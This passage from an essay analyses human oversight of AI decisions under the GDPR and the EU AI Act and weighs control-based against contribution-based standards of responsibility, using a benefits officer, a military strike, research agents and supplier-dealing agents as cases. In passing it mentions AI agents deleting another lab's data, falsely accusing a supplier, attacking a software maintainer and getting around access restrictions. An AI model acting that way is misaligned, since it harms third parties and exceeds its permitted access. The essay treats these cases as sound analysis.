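| She signs 200 drafts at speed | Most decisions probably solely automated | Design can pass; agency probably gives too little support | No human involvement in most decisions |
| She studies 20; the system issues 180 | The 180 are solely automated and need legal authorisation | Can pass if people monitor the system and can stop it | Human involvement in the 20 only |
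| Ten officers study all 200 | Not solely automated | Can pass | Human involvement in all 200 |

The second arrangement would probably make better use of the officer than her present job does, but it is the hardest to defend under Article 22 because the agency openly lets a machine decide 180 people's cases. A national law could authorise it, with safeguards such as a quick appeal to a person. Without such a law, the agency has an incentive to keep having the officer sign decisions and to say as little as possible about how long each signature takes. The AI Act does not create that incentive, because oversight of the system as a whole can satisfy the Act.

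Employing ten officers avoids the conflict but costs ten times as much in salaries, and may remove most of the agency's reason for using the system. Even then, the extra time helps only if the officers can detect the remaining errors.

### A dozen doubtful assumptions

These rules work only if people in the right position behave as legislators expect. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation, examines twelve common assumptions about oversight and considers them all unreliable. One is that a decision isn't automated if a human makes it on a system's recommendation. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS would have the organisation presume that the system operates autonomously and arrange oversight accordingly. That presumption fits the *SCHUFA* ruling well and would stop the benefits agency from treating the officer's signature as proof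 of review.

Another assumption is that supervisors can use the authority they have on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An agency that operated this way under Article 26 would have assigned oversight to people who lacked real authority, even if their job descriptions granted it.

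Authority and competence may still not be enough for effective oversight. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A supervisor can therefore meet every requirement in Article 26 and still approve discriminatory outputs because she thinks the company wants them.

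Explanations can also make human decisions worse. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy fell significantly when a system gave wrong recommendations with simple explanations. An explanation that helps a claimant challenge a decision might therefore make the officer less likely to question it. The claimant knows the facts of the case and has a strong motive to find the mistake, whereas the officer may know only what is in the file.

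Some of the EDPS's criticisms apply to the arrangement in which the officer studies only 20 files. Reviewing a sample does not protect people whose files are outside it, and a reviewer may find an error only after it has done harm. This is a real drawback, but a hurried signature gave those claimants little protection either. The EDPS recommends using what reviewers find in the sample to correct the system.

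The EDPS also describes a working example of planted errors, software called Threat Image Projection. It adds fictional weapons and other threats to luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The benefits agency could use the same method to show a regulator that its officers do more than sign.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't define a level of success. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, the officer deserves some credit if her two daily reversals are right, but the engineer who corrects the misreading of scans for every file may deserve much more. Useful contributions count under this measure wherever they come from, while Article 14 is mostly about whether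 people have the means to make them. An agency can know before launch whether it has provided those means, but it can measure the reduction in harm only later.

### Who pays when oversight fails

Neither statute has a general rule on who compensates people when human oversight fails. The AI Act follows the model of product-safety law, which is meant to keep dangerous products off the market and leaves compensation to other laws. Providers and deployers who breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but the fines don't go to people claiming compensation. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

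In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill part of this gap. The directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Article 82 of the GDPR goes further by entitling people to compensation from the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, if a breach of the regulation harms them. In the example, the controller is the agency, not the officer. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that claimants must show that the breach caused them damage.

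A claimant might prove that the agency broke Article 22 because nobody really reviewed her refusal. The agency could reply that a proper review would have missed the error, which raises again the problem of the reviewer who catches only 30 per cent of mistakes. If the officer did study the file and still missed the error, the agency has not broken Article 22. The claimant might argue instead that the agency processed inaccurate data about her, but that complaint is about the misread measurement, not the quality of the oversight.

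Most other claims for compensation depend on national law, particularly negligence and the rules on when public bodies owe damages. A breach of Article 26 may help to prove carelessness, but its effect will vary by country. The EU's product liability rules don't cover the lost benefits. For most claimants the best remedy is probably an ordinary appeal against the refusal, because they only need to show that the decision was wrong, not who should have caught the mistake.

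## Which standard fits the oversight of advanced AI

A claimant who wins her appeal gets her benefits, but the appeal does not establish who was to blame for the wrong refusal or who should pay for her months without income. A legislature could base its rules for those questions on who controlled the AI system or on who contributed to its output.

### The argument from control

The argument for a control-based standard runs as follows:

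1. Responsibility for a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it at the least cost.
2. Whoever holds control over an AI system can prevent its harms at the least cost.
3. Responsibility should therefore fall on whoever holds control.

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the person who can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". Making that person pay for the harm gives them an incentive to take precautions that would cost anyone else more. This is a good reason to make them pay, but a weaker reason to blame them, because they may have taken every precaution worth taking.

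The holder of control is often not the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose the benefits system misreads scanned measurements, and the officer has the last chance to stop each wrong refusal that results. She handles 10,000 files with scans a year, and checking each scan takes her six minutes. That is 1,000 hours a year, or $40,000 at $40 an hour. The developer could correct the fault once for $30,000. If twenty agencies have an officer in her position, their checks would cost $800,000 a year, while the correction would still cost $30,000.

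A person with power but too little knowledge may also fail to prevent harm. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged him with homicide, while nobody who had developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences. The captain had the most authority on the ship, but the people who designed its controls were better able to prevent this accident.

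A defender of the control-based standard can reply that people control a system not only by judging single outputs but also by deciding not to deploy it or by narrowing what it is allowed to do, which requires less knowledge. The officer has to know which drafts are wrong to refuse the right ones, while the agency head only has to know that the system often makes mistakes on files with scans to stop using it for them. If 2 per cent of the drafts for those files are wrong, someone who checks 300 of them thoroughly has a 99.8 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

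Michigan's unemployment agency could have used this power. It relied on a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations MIDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers may have seen different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped. Because review still left so many errors, officials could have prevented much more harm by checking a few dozen accusations before the launch and then cancelling it.

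The reply is less convincing for a very capable system whose failures are rare. A sample of 300 actions will probably not reveal a disaster that happens once in a million actions. The power to switch a system off can also fade. Once an agency has dismissed the staff who used to decide claims, it can't turn the system off without stopping everyone's benefits. Applying a control-based standard therefore means going back to when somebody still had a real choice and judging whether it was reasonable to rely on the system that much.

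A standard based on control also has to deal with people who give up control deliberately. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot later stop anyone from using the model. If only present control counted, the developer could escape responsibility by publishing the weights. A legislature could prevent this by holding the developer responsible for the decision to publish, but publishing is a contribution, so the legislature would then be relying on the contribution standard.

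### The argument from contribution

The rival argument is just as short:

1. People should answer only for what their own agency added.
2. The supervisor added nothing to the AI system's output.
3. The supervisor should therefore not answer for it.

The principle behind this argument is attractive because it protects people from blame based only on their rank. A navy that accepted it could not blame a captain only for being in command.

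However, the argument relies on an ambiguity in "added". The officer's signature made a causal difference, so in that sense she did add something. If only a substantive contribution counts, she added nothing, but then it is no longer plausible that people should answer only for what they add. For example, if a night porter opens the door of an apartment building to anyone who rings, without looking up, and one night lets in a burglar, he should answer for that, even though he did not help plan the burglary or choose the apartment.

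Signing a draft without reading it is a lot like opening that door. The officer has a better excuse than the porter, because she would have had to read several hundred pages, while the porter only had to look up. But her excuse is about what she could have known, and it would be just as good if she had written the refusal herself from a faulty summary.

A contribution-based standard also rewards people for avoiding any contribution. It would discourage companies from supervising their AI agents, just as it would discourage employers from training their drivers. Leaving a very capable system alone is often the cheapest arrangement and sometimes the most accurate one, so managers could have good reasons to stop reviewing its work and would shed their responsibility as a side effect.

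### The responsibility gap

If supervisors are not responsible for outputs they did not contribute to, perhaps nobody is. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for a related problem with machines that learn, whose later behaviour neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict. He argued that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and that holding someone responsible anyway would conflict with our sense of justice.

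His gap arises under a standard that requires both control and knowledge. A contribution-based standard can leave a different gap, because people who knew about a danger and could have removed it escape responsibility if they had no part in producing the output.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new technologies. One can also argue that whoever chose to use an unpredictable machine is responsible for what it does. A man who releases a tiger in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but he is plainly responsible for the bite. This argument is stronger if he knew the tiger was dangerous than if careful tests had suggested it was tame.

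John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only available ventilator. Danaher argues that letting a machine decide could spare people some of the burden of these choices, if we accept that nobody is then fully responsible. This has some appeal when every option is bad and nobody is at fault. It does not help with the misread measurement on page 340, because that file had a right answer that somebody could have found.

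A more practical reply is that designers and deployers still contribute when the supervisor does not. They chose the training data, decided that the system was ready, and set the officer's quota. But a person can contribute to a harm without deserving blame for it. If a hundred engineers all worked carefully and the system still misreads one scan in 5,000, each of them contributed to the errors without behaving badly.

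In that case it is right that nobody takes the blame. Leaving the claimant without compensation would be much harder to justify, since she lost the same income whether or not anyone behaved badly. Someone also needs to have a duty to correct the fault. It is therefore tolerable for nobody to be blamed, as long as the law assigns the duties to pay and to repair to someone who can carry them out.

### What the human is there to do

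How much control a supervisor needs depends on what the organisation wants the supervisor to do. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop. The person may correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, be accountable, show that someone has acted on a risk, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or connect the system to its users.

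These roles require different powers and put people in different places. If the benefits agency wants fewer errors, it should put people where tests show they prevent the most errors, which may be on the team that adjusts the system. If it wants to treat claimants with respect, it may need someone who will listen to them, even if that person decides no more accurately than the software. If it wants someone accountable, it should name that person beforehand and provide what the job requires. An employee the agency keeps on only to save her job needs no power over the system.

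An organisation treats a person unfairly when it equips her for one role and holds her responsible as if she had another. Crootof and colleagues say that a human may legitimately be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, she may be what M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes on legal and moral responsibility for events she could not affect. The benefits officer has the power and perhaps the judgment, but not the time or the information. The agency has equipped her to show that a human was involved, so it cannot fairly blame her as if it had equipped her to find errors.

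Chiodo and colleagues argue that the easier an arrangement of humans and AI is to explain, the harder it is to attribute responsibility clearly, and vice versa. If they are right, an agency that wants both intelligible decisions and one obvious person to hold responsible will have to give up some of each.

### Limits set in advance

A supervisor who sets limits before a system runs can have more control than one who approves every output. Wood (2026) defends this view in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, using Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

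Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and vibration, and cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A soldier who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy vehicles. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" if its user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. A system is "will-offloading" if people defer to its recommendations and stop deciding for themselves. Software that recommends targets for a human to approve can easily become will-offloading. On this account, humans may have better control over a weapon that nobody can recall than over a strike that an officer approved.

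Wood considers the objection that officers who set the parameters of recommendation software also make decisions in advance. Wood replies that someone who deploys an autonomous weapon must think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas someone who receives a recommendation gets involved only after the software has produced it. But the objection was about the officers who set the parameters, who get involved much earlier. Whoever decides how strong the evidence must be before the software marks someone as a target extends their will over thousands of cases. The same software can therefore extend a commander's will while replacing a lieutenant's, so it is better to apply Wood's distinction to each person's use of a system than to the system itself.

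A limit set in advance can be a substantive contribution as well as an exercise of control, but only if it changes what happens. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agents spend up to $500 without permission. If the agents would otherwise have spent more than $500 in one deal out of ten, the limit changes those deals. A limit of $1 billion would change none of them, although the company could truthfully tell a court that it had set a limit. The court should therefore ask whether the limit a careful company would have set would have prevented the harm.

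Wood's argument applies only partly to advanced AI, because Wood assumes that the weapon does not keep learning in the field and that its user knows its weaknesses. An AI agent with a broad goal may pursue it in ways that nobody thought to forbid, so instructions about how to behave don't cover much of what it might do. A company can more easily foresee the effect of limiting what the agent can access, such as bank accounts, mailboxes and other people's computers. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it unless it finds a way around the restriction.

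### Combining the standards

The objections to control mostly concern blame and credit, while the objections to contribution mostly concern victims who go unpaid and companies that stop supervising. This suggests using different standards for different kinds of responsibility:

- An organisation's duty to compensate would depend on control.
- An individual's blame would depend on informed capacity, meaning that she could have known about the problem and could have acted on it at a reasonable cost.
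- Credit would depend on contribution, and so would the division of a loss among the organisations that have to pay for it.

Suppose misread scans lead to 100 wrong refusals, each costing the claimant $10,000. The developer knew about the fault and told nobody, and the agency's quota left no time for checks. If the developer had corrected the fault, it would have prevented 90 of the refusals. If the agency had allowed enough time, its officers would have caught 30. If both had done their part, they would have prevented 93, because the officers would have caught three of the ten that remained.

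The agency first pays all 100 claimants, a total of $1 million, because it controls the use of the system and they can easily identify it. The agency and the developer then divide the loss according to what each contributed. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each party's good conduct would have achieved if it came first and if it came second. This avoids counting 27 refusals twice, as adding 90 and 30 would. The developer's average of 90 and 63 is 76.5 refusals, and the agency's average of 30 and 3 is 16.5. The developer would therefore owe the agency $765,000.

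The other seven refusals would have happened even if both had behaved well. Neither party's misconduct contributed to them, so contribution offers no way to divide that $70,000. The agency bears it because of its control. (A jury would probably divide the loss by a rougher judgment of fault, as the jury did in the Tesla case, and the evidence would rarely be this precise.)

Making the agency pay for all of an AI system's errors, but only for the careless errors of its human officers, could discourage it from using a better system. Suppose that officers working without AI get five files in 100 wrong, two of them through carelessness, and that the AI system gets three in 100 wrong. Switching to the AI system would spare claimants two errors in every 100 files, but the agency would have to pay for three errors instead of two. A legislature could avoid this by making the agency pay for every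 wrong refusal, whether a person or a machine drafted it. The agency would then pay for five errors if it kept using officers without AI and three if it switched.

The combination also assumes that someone can pay. The man whose coding agent attacked a software maintainer was anonymous, and a duty to compensate does little good if the person who owes it can't be found or has no money. Requiring insurance, as many countries already do for cars, would help when operators have no money but not when they can't be found.

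### Four cases

The differences between the standards are easier to judge in particular cases.

- **The benefits officer** signs a refusal based on the misread measurement on page 340.
- **A military officer** spends 20 seconds approving a strike, which kills a teacher whom an AI system has confused with a militant.
- **A researcher** gives forty AI agents a goal and a few instructions. They make an important discovery, but one of them deletes another laboratory's data along the way.
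- **A company** lets AI agents deal with its suppliers, and nobody reviews what they do. They falsely accuse a small supplier of fraud and cancel its contracts.

The contribution column in the table counts only substantive contributions, because on a looser reading almost everyone involved contributes.

| Case | Control | Contribution | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits officer | She and the agency are responsible | She is not; those who built the system or set her quota may be | Agency pays; she is not to blame, but whoever set the quota may be |
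| Military officer | She and her commanders are responsible | She is not; those who set the system's threshold may be | State pays; she is to blame if she could have taken longer or refused |
| Researcher | She gets credit for the discovery and answers for the deletion | She gets credit for what she shaped; she answers for the deletion only if her instructions led to it | Laboratory pays; she is to blame if she gave the agents access they did not need; credit as under contribution |
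| Company | It is responsible | Possibly nobody is | Company pays; managers are to blame if they knew of the danger and did nothing |

If control alone is enough for responsibility, the benefits officer is responsible for an error she could have found only by ignoring her quota, which is hard to accept. The researcher also gets too much credit, because authority over work is not enough to earn credit for it.

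If contribution is the only standard, the company is not responsible, and that is the hardest result to accept. A defender of the standard could fairly say that the company contributed by giving the agents access to its suppliers. But the company's decision not to review the agents counts as a contribution only if it had a duty to review them, and that duty comes from its control.

The military officer is the hardest case for the combination. She could not have learned in 20 seconds that the man was a teacher, which seems to excuse her. But she knew she had not checked. If the target was not about to attack anyone, refusing would have caused only a delay, and by approving the strike she took a serious risk with someone else's life.

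The benefits officer also knows that she has not read the file. But if she refused to sign anything she had not read, most of that day's 200 claimants would have to wait, including people whose claims the system had rightly granted. Informed capacity therefore has to include whether a person is aware of her own ignorance and what would happen if she acted on that awareness. The military officer is more to blame by that test, unless she faced severe punishment for refusing, in which case more of the blame belongs to the commanders who put her in that position. If everyone honestly believed that the system was reliable, the teacher's family might receive money and see nobody punished. That outcome is hard on the family, but punishing an officer who had no reason to doubt the target would not make it fairer.

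The researcher may also feel unfairly treated, since her laboratory pays for the deleted data while she gets only part of the credit for the discovery. But the laboratory chose to run forty agents, more than one person could watch, and it benefits from what they discover.

### Proposals in Congress

Several American proposals would place more of these losses on developers. On 19 November 2026 three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The outline includes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports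 that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also let a federal body require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

Another House Democrat, Lori Trahan, has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senators have discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). None of these proposals is law.

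Holding a developer liable for unintended actions fits the argument from least cost, because the developer can correct a fault for every user at once. The supplier in the fourth case could then recover its losses without finding a person who had made the accusation. A duty to take reasonable steps would not by itself protect the supplier as well, since the developer could take every reasonable step and the supplier could still bear the loss.

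But if only the developer had to pay, the company that ran the agents would have less reason to limit or review them. The company chose which suppliers the agents could contact and whether they could cancel contracts, and the developer may not have known about either choice. A better rule would let the supplier recover from either the company or the developer, and let whichever paid recover a share from the other, based on what each contributed.

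The SAFE AI draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. As a supervisor, the government would then be responsible, under a purely control-based standard, for harm from every model it could have blocked, even if the developer had hidden the danger from it. Few legislators would accept that, and informed capacity explains why they would be right not to. Officials who had seen evidence of a serious fault and still allowed the release could not claim that they didn't know.
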